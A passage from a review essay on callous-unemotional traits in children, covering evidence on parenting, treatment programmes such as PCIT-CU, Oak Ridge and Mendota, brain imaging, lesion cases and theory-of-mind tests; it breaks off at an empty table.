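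Lykken's theory is therefore best supported as an explanation of why some people are hard to deter, and Newman's as an explanation of when they are. These experiments give little support to either as an explanation of why some people lack concern for others. In all of them, the participant himself receives the shock, hears the noise or loses the money, so they hardly test Blair's theory that callous children do not find other people's distress unpleasant. A boy might sweat normally while waiting for his own shock but feel nothing when he sees his sister waiting for hers.

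## Discipline, warmth and treatment in families and institutions

Lykken thought that a fearless boy learns little from punishment but may still turn out well if his parents appeal to his pride. Many clinicians follow a similar rule, that punishment fails and warmth works for children with CU traits. There is rather little evidence that punishment fails. The evidence that warmth works is better, but it mostly concerns how children behave, and there is much less evidence that they come to care about other people. Many studies also combine warmth with rewards such as praise and stickers, although a parent can use either without the other.

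### Ordinary discipline at home and at school

In 1997, Wootton, Frick and colleagues published a study of how parents supervised and disciplined children aged 6 to 13. Poor parenting was associated with more conduct problems only in children without high callous-unemotional (CU) traits. Children with high CU traits had many conduct problems regardless of how their parents behaved. In 2011, Pasalich and colleagues studied boys whose parents had brought them to a clinic. Harsh, coercive parenting was more closely related to conduct problems in boys with fewer CU traits, while a lack of warmth was more closely related to conduct problems in boys with more.

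Early findings like these don't show that treatments aimed at parents would do less for callous children, although some researchers read them that way, according to *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*. Wootton's team measured bad discipline, such as harsh or inconsistent punishment. Good discipline might still help a callous child even if bad discipline makes no difference to him. The callous children may also have behaved so badly already that any effect of worse parenting would have been hard to detect.

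Later results are mixed. *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Antisocial Behavior in South Korean Children* (Hwang, Waller and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies whose results match Wootton's, but also longitudinal studies in which CU traits made no difference to the link between harsh parenting and antisocial behaviour. Some of the cited studies found that positive parenting helped children regardless of their CU traits, while others found that it helped callous children in particular.

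Facci, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Parenting and Children's Conduct Problems*, gave questionnaires to Italian mothers of three- to five-year-olds (136 mothers in the abstract, 163 in the methods section). Children whose mothers praised and involved them more were less callous, even after the researchers allowed for conduct problems. Children whose mothers punished them more harshly behaved worse, even after the researchers allowed for callousness. Wootton's result would predict that this second link is weaker in callous children, but it was not reliably weaker. The study could easily have missed such a difference, because its short scales for harsh punishment and conduct problems were both fairly unreliable (each had a reliability of 0.60).

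Hwang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in classrooms. At the beginning and end of a school year, 218 South Korean pupils aged 10 to 12 reported their own callousness, misbehaviour and engagement at school. They also reported how often their teacher rewarded good behaviour, and how often the teacher yelled at or deliberately embarrassed pupils who misbehaved. Among pupils with low CU traits, those with harsher teachers ended the year less engaged than their earlier answers would predict, but the teacher's harshness made no reliable difference among pupils with high CU traits.

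This only weakly supports the idea that callous children are less affected by harshness, because it was the only one of four such interactions to reach significance (p = 0.035). The effect also looks smaller than reported. The paper reports the slope for the less callous pupils, −0.61, as a standardised coefficient, but it matches the unstandardised slope implied by its other figures. If it is unstandardised, a difference of one standard deviation in harshness went with a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation in engagement.

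The teachers' rewards did not predict later engagement in either group, but pupils who were more callous in March reported fewer rewards from their teachers in December. Adults may become less encouraging because a child is callous, as with the adopted toddlers whose behaviour predicted harsher treatment.

Some of the better evidence for warmth comes from infancy, when children have had little chance to behave callously. Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018, *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*) filmed 272 British mothers playing with their babies for 15 minutes at about seven months. Observers rated how warm each mother was and, for the 207 babies who became upset, how promptly and suitably she responded. Children whose mothers showed little warmth and responded poorly to distress had more CU traits between the ages of two and a half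 and five. The researchers had expected only the response to distress to matter.

The babies' attachment security at 14 months did not predict their CU traits. This is a little surprising given Kochanska's finding that attachment predicted conscience in fearless children, though her result did not apply to children in general. As in most studies of ordinary families, the mothers also passed on their genes to the children and rated the children's traits.

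Wright and colleagues also cite a trial that randomly selected some children in institutions for foster care. Children whose carers responded better to their distress when they were young tended to be less callous in early adolescence, but carers' warmth made no difference. Responsiveness and affection may therefore have different effects, which general claims about warmth obscure.

### Time-out and rewards

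Parent training is the standard treatment for conduct problems in young children. A therapist teaches parents to reward good behaviour and to respond to bad behaviour calmly and consistently. The usual punishment is time-out, in which the child sits for a few minutes without toys or attention.

David Hawes and Mark Dadds (2005) followed 56 boys, aged about six on average, through a programme of this kind. Time-out was less effective for boys with high CU traits, who also seemed less upset by it. According to their parents, however, rewards worked about as well for callous boys as for the others, but no better. Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022), in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, take this as a reason to emphasise rewards more when treating callous children.

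Time-out is not very frightening and works largely by taking away other people's attention and company. A boy who gets little pleasure from company loses less by sitting alone. The STAR model's idea of low affiliation could therefore explain why callous boys shrug off time-out just as well as the fearlessness Lykken would point to, or the specific difficulty in learning from punishment that some passive-avoidance experiments suggest. A boy with low affiliation might mind losing his bicycle for a day much more than time-out.

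### A therapy adapted for callous children

Eva Kimonis, Georgette Fleming and their colleagues in Sydney adapted Parent-Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT) for young children with CU traits. In PCIT, a parent plays with the child while a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and advises the parent through a wireless earpiece. In the first phase, the parent learns to follow the child's lead, describe and imitate what he does, praise him and show enjoyment. In the second, the parent learns to give time-outs predictably when the child disobeys.

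The adapted version, PCIT-CU, changes both phases and adds another:

- During play, the therapist also coaches the parent to be openly warm and affectionate, after explaining why this matters for a child with CU traits.
- During the discipline phase, the child earns tokens for obedient and kind behaviour, which he can exchange for rewards. The parent still uses time-out.
- In seven further sessions, the child learns to recognise fear and sadness and to respond helpfully. He begins with photographs of faces and moves on to role play and real exchanges with his parent, who rewards him for using these skills.

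PCIT-CU keeps time-out, so its results cannot show that punishment is useless for callous children. They also cannot show which of the three additions helped, because every family received all of them.

In the first trial, *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues (2019) treated 23 families with children aged three to six, with no comparison group. Conduct problems and CU traits fell and empathy rose, by between 0.7 and 2 standard deviations, and these improvements were still present three months after treatment. By then, 75% of the children who completed treatment no longer had serious conduct problems, compared with 25% of those who dropped out. Families who drop out may be worse off to begin with, so this comparison is weak evidence that the therapy worked. Parents also tend to seek help when a child's behavior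 is at its worst, so some of these children would probably have improved without treatment.

Fleming and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 43 families of children aged three to seven with serious conduct problems and high CU traits. They assigned 22 families to PCIT-CU and 21 to standard PCIT. Children in both groups improved during treatment, with no significant difference between the groups. Over the next three months, only the children in standard PCIT lost some of that improvement. The table shows the results at the end of those three months for families who completed treatment. "Reliably improved" means that a child's score improved by more than measurement error would explain.

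| Three months after treatment | Standard PCIT | PCIT-CU |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct problems reliably less frequent | 71% | 88% |
| Parents reliably less troubled by them | 53% | 88% |
| No diagnosis of conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder | 69% | 62% |
| CU traits reliably improved | 27% | 29% |
| Affective empathy reliably improved | 19% | 7% |

The only significant difference in how the groups changed after treatment was in the number of behaviours that parents regarded as a problem. That number depends partly on how much a parent will tolerate. PCIT-CU may have helped parents feel more patient, which would be useful but different from changing the child. PCIT-CU showed no advantage in diagnoses.

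The trial was also too small to compare the therapies precisely. By chance, the children in standard PCIT started out more callous and much less empathetic than those in the adapted programme, though the researchers adjusted for this. Families in the adapted programme had seven extra hour-long sessions, while the others had seven phone calls averaging 14 minutes, so extra time with a therapist could explain some of the lasting benefit. Parents supplied all the ratings, and they knew how much treatment they had received.

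### The unanxious and the anxious child

Psychologists have sometimes been especially pessimistic about treating the primary, low-anxiety variant. In *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2023) recall the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman's view that primary psychopaths offered a therapist "virtually nothing to work with". To test whether children with this variant do worse in PCIT-CU, they combined the 23 children from the first trial with the 22 who had received the therapy in the second. Of these 45 children, 28 had low or average anxiety and 17 had high anxiety.

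The anxious children's behaviour improved faster during treatment. Afterwards, their tantrums and defiance became more frequent again, while the less anxious children kept their gains. Aggression stayed down in both groups. The anxious children had started with more severe problems, so part of their early improvement may have been a return to their usual level. The results do not support the idea that children with the primary variant are beyond help.

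CU traits fell at a similar rate in the anxious and less anxious children, by about five points on a 0-to-72 scale over a typical course of treatment. Among children who completed treatment, 58% of the less anxious and 36% of the anxious scored below the clinical cut-off for CU traits three months later. These figures overstate the therapy's effect because, if scores were roughly bell-shaped at the start, about a third of the less anxious children and an eighth of the anxious ones were already below the cut-off. The two groups therefore seem to have improved about equally.

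Affective empathy did not improve significantly in either group. Fleming and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the questionnaire they used to measure it, which may therefore have missed an effect of the therapy. Alternatively, parents may have rated their child as less callous because the child had become easier to live with, since a boy who now shares his toys and says sorry looks less callous whether or not he minds when his sister cries.

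### Starting worse and responding less

A callous child can benefit as much from treatment as other children and still finish with worse behaviour. Suppose two children in the same programme have conduct-problem scores, one starting at 75 and the other, who is callous, at 90. If both scores fall by 20 points, the first child finishes at 55 and the callous child at 70. A clinic that counted only scores below a clinical cut-off of 60 as recoveries would record one success and one failure, although both children had benefited equally.

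Earlier reviews did not always distinguish between less improvement in treatment and the same improvement from a worse starting point. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* cites Frick and colleagues, who reviewed 20 studies and concluded that children with high CU traits have a poorer prognosis in treatment, which could mean either.

In 2023, Samantha Perlstein and colleagues published two meta-analyses covering 60 studies of children and adolescents with disruptive behaviour. In the first, young people with high callous-unemotional (CU) traits improved by 1.08 standard deviations and the others by 1.01. But those with high CU traits started treatment 1.18 standard deviations worse than the others and finished 0.73 worse. Tomlinson and Pezzoli write that standard treatments help these young people but don't bring their behaviour into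 the normal range.

The average improvements are very similar, but both have 95% intervals running from about 0.4 to about 1.7, so a moderate difference in response could still exist. Some of the studies also had no untreated group, so the figures include any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Even so, this is the best evidence available, and it suggests that the main difference is that callous children start treatment with worse behaviour. If Hawes and Dadds are right that time-out works less well for these children, other parts of the treatment seem to compensate.

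### Whether concern improves too

Perlstein's second meta-analysis found no clear overall effect of treatment on CU traits themselves (0.09 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero). Treatments that targeted parenting did reduce CU traits slightly (0.21), but this result was based on reports from parents, who had usually taken part in the treatment and may have hoped to see a change.

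A reduction of 0.21 is small compared with the improvement of about 1 in conduct, though the conduct figure includes changes that would have happened anyway. The difference still fits the trials of PCIT-CU, where most children behaved better but fewer than a third showed a reliable fall in CU traits. A therapy based partly on tokens could improve behaviour without creating concern for others, as the reward could in the example of the child and the toy.

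Two trials that Fleming and colleagues describe tried to change the child's emotional responses more directly. In 2012, Mark Dadds and colleagues added training in recognising emotions to ordinary parent training, in a trial of 195 children aged 6 to 16. Among those with high CU traits, the combination improved empathy and reduced conduct problems more than parent training alone did. But gains in empathy or in recognising emotions did not explain the better conduct. Perhaps practising together helped parents and children get on better, or made parents more patient with a child whose coldness had seemed deliberate.

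In 2019, Dadds and colleagues worked with 40 children aged three to eight who had both conduct problems and high CU traits. All the parents received parent training. Some also learned to make more eye contact and share emotions with their child, while others learned child-led play. Parents in the eye-contact group became warmer, but their children did no better on conduct problems or CU traits than children in the play group. Average CU traits remained in the clinical range. This weakens the claim that parental warmth helps these children but doesn't refute it, because child-led play can also make parents warmer, and the trial may have compared two ways of increasing warmth.

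Some evidence links better parenting to a fall in callousness during treatment. Pisano, Muratori and colleagues (2017), in *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, describe a study of 126 Italian children whose treatment included parent training. When parents became more positive, CU traits tended to fall, whereas harsh parenting was unrelated to CU traits once the researchers took positive parenting into account. Children whose CU traits were lower partway through treatment also had parents who became more positive over the following year. A small improvement in either parent or child might encourage improvement in the other, which would help explain why it is hard to say which came first.

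Recent trials have begun to address some of these weaknesses. In *Pilot RCT of a new treatment for child conduct problems*, Sharp, Roff and colleagues (2026) offered parent training to the families of 105 British children aged 4 to 10. They then piloted a therapy involving both parents and child for the children whose conduct problems persisted. They collected reports from teachers as well as parents, which matters because treatment may change how parents see their child. *Out of Sync*, a 2026 study of PCIT, examines how well parents and children coordinate with and respond to each other. It compares children with primary CU traits, secondary CU traits and conduct problems alone. The study could help show whether treatment changes the relationship or only teaches the child which behaviour earns praise.

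### A therapeutic community at Oak Ridge

By adolescence, a person with severe CU traits may have committed violent crimes, and prison or hospital staff are more likely than his parents to be trying to change him. The most notorious attempt took place at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, mainly in the 1970s. In its therapeutic community, patients treated one another with little involvement from professional staff. They spent up to 80 hours a week in group therapy, where they confronted each other about their feelings and crimes. Some took part in naked encounter groups or received drugs, including LSD, that were supposed to break down their defences.

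Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) compared men who had spent at least two years in the programme with similar offenders who had not taken part, most of whom had gone to prison. They used hospital files to score the men on the PCL-R and counted those who scored 25 or more as psychopathic. They checked who committed another violent offence during a follow-up that averaged about ten years.

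| Violent reoffending | Treated at Oak Ridge | Not treated there |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 77% | 55% |
| Other men | 22% | 39% |

At face value, the programme helped ordinary offenders and made psychopathic ones more dangerous. Harris and Rice later suggested that both groups learned to read and talk about feelings, and that the psychopathic men used these skills to exploit people. If so, teaching someone to understand others can do harm when he doesn't care about them. The psychopathic patients behaved worse in the programme than the others, yet they were just as likely to gain positions of trust and early recommendations for release.

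The suggestion is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the men had become better at understanding people or whether they had used such skills in their later crimes. A simpler explanation is that psychopathic men did badly in a place where other patients held power and staff seldom intervened.

The comparison was also not randomised, so the treated psychopathic men may have been more dangerous in ways that the matching missed. The programme was coercive and strange, and hardly any modern therapy resembles it. D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy reviewed the wider evidence in 2004 and found too few well-designed studies to conclude that treatment makes psychopathic people worse. The Oak Ridge results are a strong reason not to run a similar programme, but they are only weak evidence against treating psychopathic people at all.

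### Rewards at Mendota

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which opened in 1995 in the grounds of a psychiatric hospital, treats boys whom the state's juvenile prisons have failed to control. Its founders thought that many of these boys were caught in a cycle in which staff punished them for defiance, and the punishment made them more hostile and left them with less to lose by defying staff again. To break this cycle, Mendota's staff keep working with a boy after he misbehaves. They also rate his behaviour often, and if he behaves well one day, he gets more privileges the next. The boys receive far more individual therapy than in an ordinary juvenile prison.

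Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) studied 141 boys who scored above 27 on the youth version of the psychopathy checklist. Fifty-six had received most of their treatment at Mendota, and 85 had received the usual treatment in juvenile prisons. In the two years after release, the boys from the prisons were more than twice as likely as the Mendota boys to commit a violent offence. The gap in serious offending persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

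This is an encouraging result for boys whom many people would consider untreatable, but it needs an independent randomised trial. Staff decided which boys went to Mendota and which stayed there, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers recorded. Caldwell also worked at the centre. The programme combines frequent rewards with more staff, psychiatric care and therapy, so its success doesn't show that the rewards were responsible. Mendota also still punishes bad behaviour by taking away privileges.

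Unlike ratings during treatment, the follow-up tests whether improvement lasted after the boys had left, when nobody was scoring their behaviour and rewarding them each day. Lasting improvement could mean that some of them had come to care more about other people. They may also have learned to control their tempers, found work or friends they did not want to lose, or decided that crime was not worth the risk of prison.

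## Brain imaging and brain lesion studies

Brain scans seem to offer a more direct test of concern than the Mendota boys' criminal records. Researchers can show a boy a frightened face and measure his brain's response, without relying on what he or his mother says about him. Most have focused on the amygdala, where Blair expects a weak response.

### What the amygdala does and what a scan measures

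The two amygdalae are small, almond-shaped structures deep in the brain, one on each side. They help people notice things that matter to them, learn which signals come before something unpleasant, and prepare the body to react. They also respond to pleasant and unfamiliar things, so amygdala activity doesn't prove that a person is afraid. Blair thinks the amygdala helps a child connect what he has done with the distress it caused.

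Functional MRI (fMRI) measures the activity of brain cells indirectly, by detecting changes in the blood's oxygen content, which rises in a region a few seconds after the cells there become more active. The image is made up of voxels, blocks about three millimetres across that each contain a huge number of cells.

The whole brain is always active, so researchers usually measure the response to fearful faces, for example, by subtracting the response to neutral ones. A small difference can mean that someone responded weakly to the fearful faces or strongly to the neutral ones. Because a blank face can look threatening, researchers often make the "neutral" faces slightly happy.

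A scan also gives researchers many chances to find a difference by luck. If they test 50,000 voxels and count any p-value below 0.001 as a difference, about 50 voxels will appear to differ even if the groups are identical. To reduce these false positives, they can set a stricter threshold for the whole brain, or choose one region in advance and test only that. Testing a single region makes a small difference easier to detect, but it can't show that the groups differ more there than elsewhere, because the other regions weren't tested.

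### Callous children and frightened faces

In *Reduced Amygdala Response to Fearful Expressions in Children and Adolescents*, Marsh, Finger and colleagues (2008) scanned 36 young people aged 10 to 17. Twelve had CU traits and a diagnosis of conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, 12 had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 12 were healthy. During the scan, they looked at faces and pressed a button to indicate whether each was male or female. The amygdala responded more to fearful faces than to neutral ones in the healthy and ADHD groups, but not in the group with CU traits. The researchers found no such difference between the groups for angry faces, which is the pattern Blair's theory predicts.

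Jones, Laurens and colleagues (2009), in *Amygdala Hypoactivity to Fearful Faces in Boys With Conduct Problems*, compared 17 boys from the Twins Early Development Study who had scored in the top 10% for both CU traits and conduct problems with 13 others of about the same age, 11 on average. The right amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the 17 boys, although they identified the sex of the faces just as accurately, so they were looking at them. The researchers used a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for the number of voxels in the amygdala.

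These two studies can't separate callousness from misconduct, because the callous children, unlike the healthy ones, had conduct problems. Marsh's team also selected its callous group using total scores on checklists that count impulsive and antisocial behaviour as well as coldness.

In *Amygdala Response to Preattentive Masked Fear in Children With Conduct Problems*, Viding, Sebastian and colleagues (2012) compared 15 callous boys with conduct problems, 15 boys with conduct problems but fewer callous-unemotional traits, and 16 ordinary boys. Each fearful face appeared for 17 milliseconds before a calm face replaced it. The right amygdala responded more to the hidden fear in the less callous boys with conduct problems than in the callous ones. None of the boys mentioned afterwards having seen fear, so a deliberate decision to ignore the faces can't explain the difference.

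But the ordinary boys fell in between, and differed significantly only from the less callous boys. The contrast between the callous and less callous boys may therefore reflect the less callous boys' sensitivity as much as the callous boys' lack of it. The researchers also compared the groups within a small part of the amygdala that they had picked because it showed the order they predicted, which tends to exaggerate differences.

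*Raging Hormones* summarises a neat account based on these findings, in which callous children's amygdalae respond too little to other people's fear, while those of many other antisocial children respond too much, as they do in maltreated children. This would fit the idea that some children don't notice distress and others lash out because they feel threatened.

### Twenty-three studies together

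Berluti, Ploe and Marsh (2023), in *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, combined 23 fMRI studies of 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. They searched the whole brain across all types of task and found no region that differed reliably between the groups after correction. When they tested only the amygdala, the right amygdala responded less to both unpleasant images and fearful faces in young people with conduct problems, while the left showed no difference.

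The amygdala was the only region that enough studies reported separately to analyze, and only 13 of the 23 studies contributed to that analysis. Five of the 13 used fearful faces, and Viding and her collaborators carried out four of those five. There is therefore less independent confirmation than one might expect from 23 studies.

Berluti and colleagues also found that the right amygdala did not respond less in studies whose participants had higher average CU scores, either for fearful faces or across all tasks. If the amygdala responds just as weakly in young people who misbehave and feel guilty about it, the weak response can't explain why others feel no guilt. The weak response may have more to do with aggression, or with whatever makes punishment a poor deterrent.

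The test was weak, though, because it compared averages between studies and ignored differences between individuals within each study. Eleven of the 13 studies reported a CU score, and in ten of these the average was between 59% and 74% of the maximum. With samples this similar, even a real effect of callousness would be hard to detect. Berluti and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis that did link CU traits to a weaker amygdala response.

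Studies that compare individuals do not agree either. *Attentional Orientation Patterns toward Emotional Faces and Temperamental Correlates* describes one in which more antisocial adolescents had stronger amygdala responses to angry faces, while CU traits made no significant difference. By contrast, *Neural Correlates of Empathy in Boys With Early Onset Conduct Disorder* reports a weaker right amygdala response in 14 boys with conduct disorder than in 15 without it when they judged what someone else was feeling. Among the boys with conduct disorder, those with more empathy had stronger responses. Meffert, White and Blair also note research suggesting that the relationship differs in young people who have suffered trauma.

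Part of the difficulty may be that a frightened face is ambiguous. In *Mapping neural activity patterns to contextualized fearful facial expressions*, Rhoads, Cardinale and colleagues (2020) told 30 adolescents that the people in the photographs were afraid of the viewer, afraid for the viewer, or afraid for themselves. More callous adolescents had a weaker right amygdala response only when the people were afraid for themselves. This condition may be the closest to concern, because the face is neither a warning to the viewer nor a reaction to the viewer. But the result came from one of several tests in a small sample, so it needs to be replicated.

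### Watching someone else in pain

Only three of the pooled studies measured responses to other people's pain, in 59 young people with conduct problems and 47 without. Those with conduct problems responded less in the right temporal pole, near the front of the temporal lobe, and in parts of the cerebellum. These were the only differences that survived correction for the whole brain. Berluti and colleagues found no difference in the anterior insula or the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, although they had expected weaker responses there. Both regions usually respond to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's.

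A 2013 study by Marsh and colleagues comes closer to testing Blair's theory than the fear-conditioning experiments do. The researchers showed pictures of painful injuries to 14 young people with psychopathic traits and 21 without, and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. The amygdala responded less in the group with psychopathic traits, most clearly when they imagined someone else being injured. Fourteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and other experiments suggest that psychopathic people respond more normally when researchers tell them to empathise.

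### Brain structure and the missing null results

Structural MRI measures the size and shape of brain regions. Many reviewers have concluded from such scans that psychopathic adults have abnormal brains. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, checked how faithfully reviewers had reported the evidence. They counted the results in 38 original studies that used the PCL-R or its screening version, and then the results that 45 reviews reported.

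| | Results counted | Positive | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 791 | 35.9% | 64.1% |
| Reviews | 1,001 | 91.0% | 9.0% |

In one of the original studies, researchers tested 40 relationships between PCL-R scores and the volume of slices of the hippocampus, a region beside the amygdala that is important for memory. Two were significant, and a later review reported those two but not the 38 null results. Lawyers have already presented brain scans as evidence in death penalty hearings, but the reviews that recommended using scans in the justice system were no more accurate than the rest.

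This doesn't prove that psychopathic people have normal brains. If there were no differences, roughly 5% of the tests should have been positive by chance, but 36% were. Journals' preference for positive results probably explains some of the excess, and one study supplied 130 of the 284 positive results. On the other hand, small studies often miss real differences. The count covers only the structure of adult brains, so it isn't direct evidence of how callous children respond to frightened faces.

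Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, reviewed 118 studies and concluded that psychopathy seems to involve abnormalities in the amygdala and connected regions, though they acknowledged that the field had reached no consensus. They cite six studies that found a smaller amygdala in psychopathic people and one that found a larger one. Their main tables list the regions where studies found something, so readers can't tell how often researchers looked and found nothing.

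Other researchers have come closer to Jalava's view. Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs published their own meta-analysis of psychopathy scans in 2020, and later joined Jalava, Griffiths and Larsen to review research on the medial frontal cortex, which is often central to theories of psychopathy. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths et al., 2024) found mostly null relationships between psychopathy and this region.

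### Larger samples

The psychologist Terrie Moffitt told MDedge, a medical news service, that testing links between brain and behaviour requires samples "in the thousands". For conduct disorder, an international consortium called ENIGMA pooled scans from 15 groups of participants, about 2,400 young people in all. *Cortical structure and subcortical volumes in conduct disorder* (Gao, Staginnus and colleagues, 2024) reports that those with the disorder had, on average, slightly less surface area across much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and slightly smaller amygdalae.

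Young people with conduct disorder and high CU traits differed from healthy young people in more brain regions than those with conduct disorder and low CU traits did. This provides some support for a link with callousness, but a direct difference between the two conduct disorder groups would be stronger evidence.

We can infer little about any one child from differences this small. If the average amygdala were a fifth of a standard deviation smaller in young people with conduct disorder, psychologists would usually call that a small effect. A randomly chosen young person with the disorder would then have a smaller amygdala than a randomly chosen one without it about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

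Results from other large samples are less consistent. *Alterations in Region‐Specific Gray Matter Volume Underlying Callous Unemotional Traits in Adolescents* (2025) related CU scores to the volume of 82 brain regions in 578 adolescents. Volume in seven regions was significantly associated with CU scores, though about four would be expected by chance at the usual threshold, and the amygdala was not among the seven. In two of the seven, adolescents with higher CU scores had more grey matter.

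Antisocial behaviour and psychopathy may even be linked to opposite differences in surface area. *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure* links lifelong antisocial behaviour to a smaller cortical surface, as ENIGMA does for conduct disorder. Yet in the study of 800 prisoners who rated their own concern for others, the more psychopathic men had a larger surface, as PsyPost, a psychology news site, also reports. The comparison group may explain this, because the prisoners' study compared psychopathic men with other prisoners, many of whom presumably also had long histories of antisocial behaviour. The smaller surfaces in the other two studies may therefore have more to do with antisocial behaviour than with coldness. PsyPost describes a German study that fits this explanation, since smaller brain volumes went most consistently with high scores for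 impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

Even a reliable brain difference would not show that a child was born with it. Stéphane De Brito, who worked on the ENIGMA study, told Medical Xpress (2024) that the causes of such differences are unclear and that he suspects early adversity plays a part. Frazier, Ferreira and Gonzales (2019), in *Born this way?*, reviewed 50 biological studies of psychopathy and related traits and found that 33 had not accounted for any feature of the participants' environment. *Independent Impacts of Maltreatment and Amygdala Volume on Worsening Callous-Unemotional Traits* (2025) linked maltreatment and amygdala volume, independently of each other, to worsening CU traits.

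### A woman without amygdalae

Brain scans can show that a weak amygdala response is associated with callousness, but not that it causes callousness. Studying people with brain damage is a better way to test causation. If people need an amygdala to care about others, someone who loses both amygdalae should stop caring.

S.M., an American woman, lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease, probably in late childhood. In 1994, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that she could not recognise fear in faces. Later researchers had her hold snakes and took her through a haunted house, but neither frightened her. In a conditioning experiment, she could say which signal came before a loud horn, but her skin did not respond to that signal, much like the German offenders who knew which face came before a shock.

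S.M. has the same trouble with fear as Hare's bank robber, but she is not psychopathic. Researchers who have known her for years describe her as friendly and, if anything, too trusting. In 2005, Adolphs and colleagues found that she failed to recognise fear because she did not look at people's eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised it normally.

S.M.'s case is strong evidence that a person can go on caring about others without an amygdala. It is weaker evidence against Blair's theory, which is about how children learn to care. S.M. may have learned that hurting people is unpleasant years before she lost her amygdalae. A fair test would need someone who never had working amygdalae.

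The closest evidence comes from macaques whose amygdalae David Amaral and colleagues damaged at two weeks old. The monkeys grew up unusually unafraid of objects but more afraid of other monkeys, and much of their social behaviour was intact. This suggests that early damage doesn't simply make an animal cold, though there is no known way to test macaques for guilt. Some human evidence also supports Blair's view. In 2010, René Hurlemann and colleagues tested identical twins with the same disease as S.M. and found that they shared other people's feelings less than healthy people did, but understood those feelings normally. The textbook account of psychopathy describes the same combination, but nobody has reported that the twins are psychopaths.

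### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

Damage to the front of the brain can produce a condition that looks much more like psychopathy. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both had grown up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally. Both lied, stole, attacked people and neglected their own children, and showed no remorse.

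These cases meet the condition about ordinary upbringing better than almost any others. They show that good parents and a comfortable home may not be enough if a child's brain can't make use of what they offer. But the two patients did not have intact moral understanding, which is the other condition. Given moral dilemmas, they reasoned like much younger children, mostly about how to avoid punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still explain the rules, even if they stop following them. The prefrontal cortex may therefore matter more for learning moral rules than for remembering them.

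The two also behaved more impulsively than the textbook psychopath and made little effort to cover their tracks. Researchers may have heard of them only because they got into so much trouble, in which case other people with early damage could have turned out better. Most callous children have no obvious brain injury, and Deming and colleagues' mostly null results make it doubtful that psychopathic adults usually have a milder version of the same damage.

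### Kidney donors

If a weak response to other people's fear makes it harder to care about them, unusually caring people might respond more strongly than average. Marsh and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 19 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who had not. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala that responded more to fearful faces, and they were better at recognising fear.

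The donors had undergone surgery for someone else's benefit, which is better evidence of concern than any questionnaire. The result suggests that sensitivity to fear may vary along a continuum, with callous children towards one end and donors towards the other. But the study was small, and it scanned people after they had donated, so it can't show whether a responsive amygdala made them generous. It also isn't obvious how it would, since many such donors never meet the recipient beforehand and so see no frightened face that could prompt them to act. They must already care about people they can't see, and the scans don't explain how they came to do so.

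### What can be said about the amygdala

The right amygdala responds somewhat less to other people's fear in young people with conduct problems than in others. This plausibly makes concern harder to learn, especially if the weakness is present from early childhood, but nobody has shown that it does. The psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin showed a strong amygdala response when warned of a shock to themselves, so the popular idea that a psychopath's amygdala doesn't work is wrong, or at least far too simple. A scan can't identify a callous child or show that he was born that way.

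## Tests of whether psychopathic people understand feelings and moral rules

The claim that psychopathic people fail to acquire concern for others requires that they understand what others feel and what the moral rules are. If they lack this understanding, they may be ignorant rather than indifferent. An indifferent person might have some idea of what it is like to depend on dialysis, just as someone who donates a kidney to a stranger does, but be unmoved by it.

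### Working out what people think

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In 1996, James Blair and colleagues tested it in 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 others. The offenders read short stories whose characters say things they don't literally mean, such as white lies and double bluffs, and explained why the characters said them. The psychopathic offenders did about as well as the rest. One would expect this of people who deceive others successfully, since they have to keep track of what their victims believe.

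Children with autism often have trouble with such tests, and they can also seem uncaring. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared four groups of boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with both conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits, 23 with conduct problems alone, 21 with autism and 31 ordinary boys.

In one task, the boys heard about a boy and a girl who have chocolate to share. He hides it in his bag while she is out of the room, but she sees him through the window without his knowing. The participants had to say where he thinks she will look for the chocolate. In another task, they described cartoons in which two triangles moved as if, for example, one were tricking the other. They also imagined hurting another child to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about the consequences. In the last task, they rated how afraid, guilty or embarrassed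 they would feel in various situations.

Compared with the ordinary boys, the callous boys said they would care less about the victim's feelings and more about being the boss, and they expected to feel less fear. They were not significantly worse at working out what others thought. The autistic boys did worse than the ordinary boys on both theory-of-mind tasks, but they reported about as much concern for the victim and as much fear.

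| Average score | Callous | Conduct problems only | Autistic | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
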